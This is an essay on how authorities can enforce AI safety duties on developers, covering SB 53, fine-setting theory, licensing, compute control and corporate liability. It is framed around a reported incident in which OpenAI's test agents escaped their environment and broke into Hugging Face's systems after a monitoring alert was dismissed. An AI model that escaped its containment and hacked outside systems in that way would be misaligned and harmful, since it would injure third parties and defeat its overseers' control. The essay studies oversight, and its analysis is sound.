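# Enforcing safety obligations on AI developers without relying on their compliance

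## What does it mean to enforce a safety duty without relying on the developer?

A safety duty on an AI developer is an obligation to keep AI models from causing serious harm. Some of these duties come from statutes, and others from companies' public promises. Both kinds are hard to enforce because the company usually knows far more than outsiders about whether it has complied, and in many cases it also wrote the standard. A duty works without relying on the developer if it still has some effect when the company is careless or unwilling to comply.

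In this field, a developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes frontier developers as a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

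Safety duties can apply at three stages: training, internal deployment, and release. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, either before a public release or without one. At release, outsiders get access. The stages matter because a law can cover one and miss another. In SB 53, "deploy" refers only to making a model available to third parties, and separate provisions cover internal use.

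The usual duties are also few. A developer must assess the risks of its models, apply safeguards against them, report serious incidents, and refrain from releasing a model if the risk is too high. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is their own plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. It also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. Its requirements on release are weaker than the usual duty, because the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the company still makes the decision.

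Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some practices. They counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

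Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed to an autonomous AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack, and at that point neither did OpenAI. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

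According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents under test on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical scenario, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes the test environment.

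All of this happened inside the company, before any release of the prototype, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered how OpenAI ran the test.

### Four things that enforcement can mean

People use "enforcement" to mean several different activities. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorted legal methods by the type of sanction, when someone acts, and who acts. For AI developers, it helps to separate four aims.

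Deterrence means making the consequences of a breach serious enough that the developer chooses not to commit one. Compensation means making the developer pay the people it has harmed. Prevention means keeping a dangerous activity from starting, for instance by refusing to permit it. Stopping means ending an activity already under way. A nearly pure example of stopping came in June 2026, when the United States government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and, according to the Center for American Progress, forced their removal from public access.

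One tool can serve two aims. For example, damages in a lawsuit compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them may also deter the developer. When the developer does not want to cooperate, deterrence and compensation leave the decision with the developer and change its consequences, while prevention and stopping can take the decision away. An authority (any public body that can enforce a duty, such as a regulator or an attorney general) or a third party has direct control when it can block the activity whatever the developer wants.

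The Hugging Face case shows how much the aims differ in practice. A penalty could have deterred OpenAI only by influencing its decisions in June, when the alert came in and a false alarm must have seemed plausible. Compensation could have covered Hugging Face's cost of rebuilding its compromised machines afterward. Prevention would have required someone outside OpenAI to examine the test environment before the test began. Stopping the test would have required an outsider who knew it was running and had the power to end it, and there is no sign that any authority was in that position.

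Authorities did have the post. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve evidence and to "cease and desist" from evaluations of this kind until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They threatened further action, and destroying evidence can bring sanctions if a lawsuit follows. But no court order backed their request to stop the tests, so OpenAI could decide whether to continue them.

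### Outward and genuine compliance

A duty backed by a penalty can also fail in a less obvious way, because a company can produce every document the law requires without reducing the danger. This is outward compliance, meaning documents and procedures that look like genuine compliance but don't achieve the duty's purpose.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that publishes an excellent framework and ignores it breaks the law, as does one that publishes nothing. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework is harder to deal with. The legislators acknowledge this limit in the act's findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

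Suppose a plan had required OpenAI to run a monitoring tool during dangerous tests and keep staff on call for alerts. On 27 June the tool raised an alert and the staff responded. An inspector could have marked both requirements as met, and the test would still have continued into July. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

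The people on call may have acted in good faith and simply misjudged what they saw. Relying on a developer therefore means relying on its competence as well as its honesty, and a regime designed only to detect dishonesty would have missed the decision of 27 June.

### The four questions

Four questions show where any given regime leans on the developer:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who supplies the evidence about whether the developer has met it?
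3. Who must carry out the safe act?
4. Who can impose a consequence if the developer refuses?

A regime relies on the developer wherever the answer is "the developer".

Enforcement usually relies on the developer to some degree. For example, SB 53 leaves much of the reporting to developers, but forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes the authority less dependent on the company's word for evidence, but doesn't end that dependence, because the authority can enforce the prohibition only if it learns the truth some other way.

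A bad answer on evidence can spoil a good answer on consequences, so the four answers can't simply be added up into a score. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had told law enforcement, but it could not name the model. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, investigators might have traced the agents eventually, but until then an authority that could levy enormous fines would not have known whom to fine.

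Another reason to be most suspicious of the evidence question is that a developer's account can change. OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity, and only the technical report of 26 August revealed that the company had not known about the breach for about a week. AI companies have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Authorities also start with what developers tell them. California, which has since sued OpenAI over the incident, alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 losses of control after reporting 27 publicly, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The European Commission began its inquiries by asking OpenAI and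 Anthropic for information, Bloomberg reports.

There is still a decent argument for some reliance on the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect large gaps in information and technical competence between regulators and the companies they oversee. An authority that wrote its own containment rules today might write bad ones, or good ones that are out of date within months. But this argument is strongest where the developer is both able and willing to comply, and an enforcement regime also has to handle cases where the developer is unable or unwilling.

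### One duty under five regimes

The duty that failed in July was to keep a dangerous model contained during testing. The table applies the four questions to that duty under five kinds of regime, each in its typical form.

| Regime | Who sets the standard? | Who supplies the evidence? | Who carries out the safe act? | Who can impose a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Developers | Developer, perhaps with an auditor it has engaged | Developer | Nobody, under the pledge itself |
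| Self-written plan backed by fines | Developer | Mostly the developer; sometimes its employees or the public | Developer | Authority, usually through a court |
| Outside audit | Developer or an outside body | Auditor, largely from the developer's material | Developer | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds one |
| Licence | Authority | Developer as applicant; authority if it inspects | Developer | Authority, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
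| Control of compute | Authority | Partly the data-centre operator | Operator can end the test; only the developer can contain it | Authority or operator |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September 2026. The accord asks them to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is very nearly the duty discussed here. The companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and it leaves the companies to set the standards among themselves. An auditor who found a leaky test environment would report it to a committee of the company's own board. If the board then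 did nothing, the company would have broken its pledge but would not have violated any new law.

Under a self-written plan backed by fines, the developer no longer controls the last answer. Scholars call this management-based regulation. The law requires a company to write and follow its own risk plan but does not fix what the plan contains. Under SB 53, for example, the plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so its scope includes a test like the one in July. The company decides how strong the containment must be. The company must send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state can also get information from others, since the act protects certain employees who report dangers and lets members of the public report incidents. If the company breaks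 its own plan, only the Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Outside audits address the second question. They check the developer against its own plan or an external standard, and can find things that the developer overlooked or preferred not to mention. How much they find depends on access. After the July incident, OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, and they published a 91-page analysis. That was a lot of access by industry standards, and METR called it an excellent precedent. But Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the 27 June alert and the decision to let the test run, both of which the public learned about from OpenAI's own report.

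van der Merwe and colleagues describe a licensing regime as one in which companies must seek permission from regulators before certain activities, such as developing systems that are especially likely to pose serious national security risks. An authority could set minimum conditions for a test environment and refuse permission for the test until the applicant had met them. If the only sanction is a fine, the developer can carry on while a slow or underinformed authority fails to act, but under a licensing regime it has to wait for permission. Licensing still relies on the developer in two ways. First, the developer writes the application, which could include reassuring descriptions such as "highly isolated", the phrase OpenAI used for its July test environment. Second, a licence is a legal permission, so a company that runs the test without one faces punishment afterwards but is not physically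 prevented from running it.

Control of compute can let an authority stop a test without the developer's agreement. If the test runs on chips that someone else operates, the authority can order the operator to shut them off. None of the other four regimes gives an outsider that power on its own. But the operator cannot build a secure test environment or monitor the agents inside it, so the authority can only enforce a ban on running the model, not the original duty to run it safely. That may be enough if the model is sufficiently dangerous.

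The switch also helps only if the person who controls it has a reason to use it. A data-centre operator can see how much computing a customer uses, but probably cannot tell from that alone whether the customer's agents are solving an exercise or breaking into another company. On 27 June the alert went to OpenAI's staff. A developer that owns its data centres also controls the switch, unless the authority has some separate control over the chips.

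## When does the threat of a fine change what a company does?

If an authority can only fine a developer, the developer still decides what to do, so the fine has to make the safe choice cheaper. Economists have a fairly simple theory of when a fine does that. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, trace the theory to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and Gary Becker, whose 1968 article revived the subject after economists had largely ignored it since Bentham.

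### Removing the gain and charging for the harm

Suppose a company gains an amount G by breaching a duty, for example by skipping a safety test that would delay a release. With probability p an authority catches the company and imposes a fine F, so the expected penalty is p × F. A company that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, breaches the duty if G is larger than the expected penalty. The fine therefore removes the gain from the breach when

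p × F > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

The company pays only if someone notices the breach, the authority proves it, and a court imposes the fine. If each step has a 60% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, p, the probability that the company pays, is only about 0.2.

A different condition starts from the harm, h, that the breach does to other people. The aim is to make the company act as if it would suffer the harm itself, which means setting the expected penalty equal to the harm:

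p × F = h, or equivalently F = h/p.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive this by asking which fine leaves society best off. They first assume that the authority fines every offender. Potential offenders differ in how much they would gain from the act, and everyone whose gain g exceeds the fine f commits it. Each act adds g − h to social welfare, where h is the harm. Raising the fine slightly deters the people whose gain just equals f, and for each of them society avoids the harm h and loses the gain f. This raises welfare when f is below h and lowers it when f is above h, so the best fine is f = h. If the authority catches only a fraction p of offenders, the fine has to be h/p to have the same effect.

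A fine can be set to remove the company's gain or to charge it for the harm to others, and these can require very different amounts. Suppose skipping the test is worth $100 million to the developer and does $1 billion of harm, and the developer has a 20% chance of being fined. Removing the gain takes a fine above $500 million, while charging for the harm takes $5 billion. If skipping the test is instead worth $2 billion, removing the gain takes more than $10 billion, but the fine that charges for the harm is still $5 billion. The developer will then skip the test, because its expected penalty is only $1 billion. In the economists' model, this is a good outcome because the gain exceeds the harm. I doubt many legislators who had written a duty to contain dangerous models would agree, and Polinsky and Shavell note that some scholars question whether gains from harmful acts should count at all.

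Craswell (1999) argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that the right size for a fine depends on the kind of rule it enforces. If a law sets a clear standard and courts never punish a company that meets it, any fine large enough to make compliance cheaper will work. The fine could even be infinite, because a company can always avoid it by complying. But if a company must pay for every harm regardless of how careful it was, or if courts make mistakes, a fine that is too high will make companies spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth.

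Most of a developer's duties are standards, such as publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents. The natural aim of a fine for breaching a standard is to remove what the developer gained from the breach, provided that courts can reliably tell whether the developer met the standard. They may not be able to if the safety framework is vaguely worded. The authority also needs to estimate the gain, and the developer knows far better than anyone else what a week's delay would have cost it. Estimating the harm is no easier when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened.

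### The sums for a frontier developer

The $5 billion fine in the example is five thousand times SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or $1 million in under eight minutes. This comparison understates the burden of a fine because revenue is not profit. Still, with p at 0.2, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $200,000, so a developer that cares only about money would gain from any breach that saves it more than that.

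A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company's revenue. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on providers of general-purpose models. If p is 0.25, the expected cost of the maximum fine is 0.75% of annual turnover, or about 2.7 days of revenue. For a company with revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion and its expected cost about $500 million.

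That is enough to remove the gain from the $100 million shortcut. It is not enough if the breach lets a developer release a leading model a month before its rivals and the head start is worth $1 billion. Both calculations assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine.

### Why not simply multiply the fine?

If p is low, the obvious remedy is to raise F. Becker argued that catching offenders uses resources while a fine only transfers money, so an authority could halve its chance of catching offenders, double the fine and keep the same expected penalty at lower cost. It could repeat this until the fine reached the most an offender could pay.

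Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to set some fines below the maximum. One is that a company choosing between a small breach and a large one needs a reason to prefer the small one. If a late incident report already brings the maximum fine, the developer risks no larger fine by hiding the incident. People may also think it unfair to impose an enormous fine for a minor breach, or to punish one offender severely while most others escape.

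Mistakes by courts weaken the threat as well. Let a be the chance that a court clears a guilty company, and c the chance that it punishes an innocent one, once the authority has brought either before it. The company then breaches the duty if

G > (1 − a − c) × p × F.

Punishing innocent companies weakens deterrence because it narrows the difference between the penalties a company can expect if it obeys and if it disobeys. Suppose an authority wrongly clears 20% of the guilty companies it investigates and wrongly fines 10% of the innocent ones. A fine with an expected penalty of $1 billion before accounting for these errors then deters only as much as an error-free one of $700 million. Deterrence also depends on how likely a company thinks it is to be punished, and companies may take some time to notice that an authority has hired more inspectors.

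Craswell makes the more basic objection that multiplying the fine is almost never necessary. In his example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could change its operations to limit the damage to $5 million, which would reduce the expected harm by $10,000. If it has only a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak, the change saves it only $2,500 in expected liability, which is too little incentive. Multiplying damages by four restores the full $10,000.

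But this assumes that the chance of paying stays at 25% however the firm behaves. Suppose the safer operations also reduce that chance to 10%. The firm's expected liability then falls from $15,000 to $5,000, so it saves exactly $10,000 with no multiplier. Multiplying by four would give the firm four times as much incentive as it should have.

How much the threat of a fine changes what an AI developer does depends on how well outsiders can tell whether it is being careful. If they can't tell, a careful developer is no less likely to pay a fine than a careless one. Before July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been able to judge how well it contained its tests.

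### The deterrence trap

A company cannot pay a fine larger than what it has, a limit that the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) gives the example of a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of being caught is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million to cancel the gain. The company can't pay that, so raising the fine above $10 million would not deter it any more. Nor can a company be threatened with prison, which might still deter an individual in the same position.

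Coffee thought the trap would apply especially to safety violations, because they are easier to conceal than the price-fixing cases economists usually studied. A price-fixing conspiracy involves many companies and many people who might talk, whereas a safety violation can stay inside one firm, whose managers may persuade themselves that they made a reasonable judgement.

The largest AI developers can face larger fines before they are unable to pay. A $5 billion fine would hurt Anthropic, but the company could perhaps pay it, since it is about 27 days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the fine for the same $1 billion harm would be $100 billion, or about a year and a half of revenue. A smaller developer runs out of money much sooner. If it has $200 million and p is 0.2, the expected cost of any fine is at most $40 million, so the $100 million shortcut stays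 profitable whatever maximum fine the law sets.

Fines well below this limit already hurt people who had no part in the breach. Coffee traces the cost from shareholders to creditors, then to employees who lose their jobs when the company cuts spending, and finally to customers, if the company can raise its prices. He argues that judges know this and impose lower fines as a result. In the major American case over price-fixing of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and the largest was General Electric's, at $437,500. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum for such offences was $50,000 per count, prosecutors asked for it in fewer than a third of the cases they won.

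A company facing a severe fine can warn politicians and unions that it may have to close plants. A frontier developer could give a similar warning to businesses that depend on its models. So if a legislature raises the maximum fine, the probability of a company being fined may fall, or courts may impose only a fraction of the maximum.

Severe penalties can also pressure innocent companies to settle. Coffee imagines a company that faces a $30 million claim with a 10% chance of success. Its expected loss is $3 million, so it does better to settle for $2.5 million than to fight. He considers this danger smaller when a public authority brings the case. His remedies include an "equity fine", paid in the company's shares, and punishing individual managers as well as the firm.

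### Do fines and inspections deter companies?

The evidence on punishment alone is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic review of legal strategies against corporate crime. It found 265 eligible studies, ranging from surveys that asked people what they would do in an imagined business dilemma to analyses of official records. The reviewers grouped the studies by type of intervention and by whether the researchers had measured individuals, companies or whole areas, then averaged the effects within each group.

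Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. None of the averages for punitive sanctions was significant. Inspections and other regulatory policies had mixed results. Combinations of measures did better, with small but significant effects on both individuals and companies.

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reached a similar result from 80 effects in 58 studies. Combined measures consistently deterred companies, while regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect, and not in every type of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other interventions. The evidence organisation 3ie places high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one, whose conclusion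 is more encouraging.

These results don't refute the theory, because most of the studies tested punishments as they existed in practice. Simpson and colleagues note that offenders generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The theory also implies little deterrence when p and F are both small. But the less rigorous studies in their review tended to find stronger effects, which is a reason not to assume that better research would show fines to be more effective. Yeager (2016) concludes in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* that companies respond to risks and rewards, but less to legal sanctions than the classic model implies.

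Environmental enforcement gives a clearer test, because regulators record violations month by month. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used data from 1988 to 1996 on 217 American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. It compared each mill's record before and after regulators fined that mill or another in the same state.

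One additional fine against a mill reduced violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine, and mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the one that had. The effect was less than half as large in the second year. Formal orders and warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

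The fines were small. The mills received 24 fines averaging $48,000 against 423 violations, or about $2,700 per violation. The large effect of such small fines suggests that either compliance was cheap or a fine hurt a mill in ways beyond the money. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. A $1 million fine could also hurt an AI developer in these ways, in which case comparing it with eight minutes of revenue would understate its effect. But a mill could often avoid a violation through better maintenance and more attention, while a developer may have to give up weeks of its lead over competitors to comply.

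The mills also differed from AI developers in that their monthly reports showed violations even when no inspector had visited. Employees who falsified the reports risked prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present. The regulator's main problem was deciding whether to punish violations it already knew about, while an authority overseeing AI developers often has to find violations first.

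Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the wider research and found that enforcement significantly reduced emissions as well as violations. This is evidence that companies polluted less rather than just improving their paperwork, at least where the harm comes out of a pipe and can be measured. Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, also found important deterrent effects, but concluded that deterrence cannot explain all of companies' environmental behaviour.

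### Probability, size and speed

More inspections do not necessarily improve compliance much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. An earlier version of the paper reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet their compliance improved only slightly.

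Duflo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. In simulations, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. For AI, this favours spending on finding out which developers and tests are most dangerous before spending on routine visits to every developer.

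Research on workplace safety is more favourable to inspections. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety*, pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. Results varied widely, though, and the two most recent studies together showed a reduction of only 11%. The review did not grade the new studies for risk of bias. It also describes an American study in which companies that had committed violations in one state later committed fewer there but more in other states. The same could happen if a state regulates AI developers on its own.

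The evidence on whether larger fines work better is mixed. Several of the studies that Schubert and colleagues reviewed found that high penalties improved safety and low ones did not. But an American study found that workplace deaths were lower where there were more inspections and consultations, not where average penalties were higher. Among the paper mills, a 1% larger fine was associated with only a 0.11% fall in violations, so doubling the fine would reduce violations by about 7%. Going from no fine to some fine made a much bigger difference. None of these studies examined fines close to the billions in the examples above, so they don't show whether fines that large would deter a frontier developer.

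Speed has the least direct support. Deterrence theorists usually want punishment to be swift, but Shimshack and Ward found large effects even though regulators took more than five months on average to impose a fine. They did not compare fast fines with slow ones. They did find that the effect fades, so an authority needs to keep punishing violations rather than rely on a famous case every few years. AI regulators have a separate reason to act quickly, because within five months a developer may have replaced the model that caused the problem.

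An authority can also raise the probability of detection by reducing fines for companies that report their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell show that this need not weaken deterrence much. If a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of p × F, the authority can set the fine for a company that reports itself just below that amount. With a $5 billion fine and p at 0.2, a developer that reported itself would pay slightly under $1 billion. Under a $1 million cap, it would have to pay less than $200,000, and it might easily lose more from the publicity than it saved on the fine.

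### Harm that nobody can undo

The paper mills learned from past violations, and rivers can recover from a month of excess discharge. But when a violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the first one may do so. A fine imposed afterwards cannot repair the damage, and the threat of a fine may be too weak to prevent it.

Suppose a breach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion, and the company is worth $500 billion. Even if an authority were certain to take everything the company owned after the disaster, the expected penalty when the company makes its decision would be only $500 million. If the authority had a 20% chance of doing so, the expected penalty would be $100 million. If the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway, the threat of a fine adds no deterrence.

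Fining a dangerous act, whether or not harm follows, eases this problem. Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with punishing it after the tank bursts. The fine for the act can be much smaller because it has to reflect only the expected harm. In the trillion-dollar example, the fine would be $5 billion if p is 0.2, which a company worth $500 billion could pay.

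The authority then has the difficult task of detecting carelessness that has not yet hurt anyone. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test environment in July, the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June would probably have remained an internal matter.

Even a well-designed system of fines fails to prevent some breaches. Polinsky and Shavell show that an authority should normally accept some underdeterrence, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it saves. That is sensible when society can absorb and repair the harm. For harms it can't, they describe incapacitation, a sanction that removes the offender's ability to do harm, for instance by withdrawing a company's right to operate in a market. How severe this sanction should be does not depend on the chance of catching the offender, but to prevent a catastrophe, the authority has to impose it before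 any harm occurs.

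## Who in a company should bear the penalty?

When an authority fines a developer, most of the money comes from shareholders, although employees, managers and directors made the decisions that led to the breach. Their knowledge, earnings and time horizons differ from the company's. A fine that would deter the company if it were a single person may therefore have little effect on anyone who could have prevented the breach.

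Pay is one reason. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) describes the drug company Valeant, whose chief executive got no extra shares if shareholders' three-year return was below 15%, and about 1.2 million if it was 45% or more. Valeant bought drugs that had no clear competitor and raised some prices by 600%. An AI executive on a similar contract would gain from an early release and might have left before the consequences appeared. Junior staff face a different pressure, the risk of dismissal. Coffee's *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability* points out that prison is worse than dismissal but much less likely, so employees may cut legal corners when managers hint that they should.

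Shareholders could replace the managers, but most have little reason to watch them. Institutions own more than 70% of the shares in large American companies, and the biggest investors own shares in thousands of companies. A fine on any one company hardly affects them. Coffee cites an estimate that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. When the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, Facebook's share price rose.

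### Making the company answer for its employees

American federal law makes a company criminally liable for almost any crime an employee commits on the job, as Diamantis (2018) explains in *Clockwork Corporations*. Prosecutors don't have to prove that senior managers knew about the crime, which helps when many people share a decision. The rule also gives the company a reason to restrain its staff rather than push them to take legal risks.

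Critics object that the penalty punishes shareholders who knew nothing of the crime. Coffee replies that civil damages do the same, and that large investors now have enough votes to remove a board.

The rule is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it attributes an employee's crime to the company and an agent is not an employee. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its models to break into Hugging Face, so prosecutors might find no human crime to attribute. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, faced a similar problem in April 2026, when he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The office also demanded charts listing OpenAI's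 executives and senior managers on three dates.

### A reason not to look

The law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company may be better off monitoring its staff less if it is liable however hard it tried to prevent their crimes. Monitoring deters wrongdoing because employees are more likely to get caught, but it also produces evidence that an authority can use against the company.

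Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search its logs for incidents in which its agents escaped their test environment. The logs contain one such incident, and the fine for it is $100 million. If nobody searches, the authority has a 10% chance of learning about it. The fault that caused it stays in place and causes a second incident, with the same fine and the same chance of discovery. Without a search, the developer's expected penalty is therefore $20 million.

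A search costs $1 million and lets the developer repair the fault before the second incident. But it leaves reports, messages and employees who know what happened, which raises the authority's chance of learning about the first incident to 40%. Searching and keeping quiet therefore costs the developer $41 million, about twice as much as not looking. Doubling the fine widens the gap, because searching and keeping quiet then costs $81 million and not looking costs $40 million.

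Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a remedy in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). The company stays liable, but pays much less if it monitors properly, reports what it finds and cooperates. In the example, the developer will search and report if the reduced fine is below $19 million. Polinsky and Shavell's discount for self-reporting would be too small here. It would persuade a developer that had already found the incident to report it, because any fine below $40 million is better for the developer than staying silent, but it would not persuade the developer to look for the incident in the first place.

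If the reduced fine for reporting is small, the developer may take too little care to prevent incidents. If each incident does $50 million of harm, a developer that reports should still pay about $50 million. Searching is then worthwhile only if the fine for a developer that neither searches nor reports exceeds $255 million. Arlen and Kraakman's system therefore needs severe penalties as well as leniency.

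Under SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, the expected penalty for not looking in this example would be $200,000. The search costs more than that, so searching would cost the developer more than not searching, even with complete forgiveness. SB 53's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never looks may never have to report one.

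Developers have other reasons to look for problems, including wanting their products to work. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), a Florida court filing cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But these investigations became public after the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention, so they are weak evidence of how hard a developer would look without public scrutiny.

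American sentencing rules already offer something like Arlen and Kraakman's discount. They reduce a convicted company's fine if it had a compliance programme, and reduce it further if it reported the crime before the government was about to find out. Coffee reports that companies rushed to adopt compliance programmes, but only five of more than 3,000 sentenced companies received the reduction for self-reporting. He also cites an estimate that about 3% of corporate defendants self-reported in 2012.

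Companies may be finding wrongdoing without reporting it. A study of several large multinationals' internal records, which Coffee also cites, found at least two recorded instances of misconduct per company per week. Arlen's argument explains why a company might not look for misconduct, but these companies had looked and did not disclose what they found.

Leniency has worked better against price-fixing cartels. The US Justice Department gives immunity to the first member to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer with an incident in its own logs has no partner that could confess first, though it may worry that an employee will report the incident.

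### Paying the fine in shares

Coffee first proposed the equity fine in 1981 as a way to impose a large penalty on a company without forcing it to cut jobs or close. Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and has 100 million shares. To impose a $4 billion fine, a court orders it to issue 25 million new shares to a fund for victims. The fund then owns 20% of the company's 125 million shares, and an investor who owned 10% of the company now owns 8%. The fund sells its shares over time to pay compensation.

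A fine paid in shares takes no cash from the company, so it does not reduce what the company can pay employees or creditors. This eases the deterrence trap, because a company's shares can be worth far more than the cash it can raise. Such a fine doesn't help after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, because the shares would then be worth nothing.

The main objection is that shareholders bear the whole cost. Coffee accepts this and argues that large investors would respond by supervising managers more closely. Scotland and Australia have studied the idea, but he thinks the United States is unlikely to adopt it.

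An equity fine on OpenAI would fall partly on the charity that is supposed to keep the company safe. That charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and held about 26% of it after the 2025 restructuring, a stake worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A 20% equity fine would reduce that stake to about 21%, although the Foundation might keep its right to appoint the company's directors.

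### Probation, monitors and deferred prosecution

In American federal cases, a judge can also change how a convicted company operates by putting it on probation with conditions it cannot refuse. Coffee suggests limiting senior executives' share-based pay during probation. The executives would lose money as a group even if prosecutors could not prove which of them had tolerated the crime, so each would have a reason to restrain reckless colleagues.

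Some executives might leave for a company without such limits. Coffee doubts that many would, because much of their value lies in knowing how their own firm works. He concedes that some star employees, such as traders, can move easily. Leading AI researchers probably can too, so a developer might lose people it needs to make its models safer.

A judge can also appoint a monitor, or a company can agree to one in a settlement. The monitor is an outsider who checks whether the company is making the required reforms and reports on its progress. With enough access, a monitor at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June without waiting for the company to disclose it. But monitors usually arrive only after an authority has proved or settled a case. They can recommend changes and report failures, but they do not run the company. Diamantis would go further and replace corporate fines with reforms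 that judges order and supervise.

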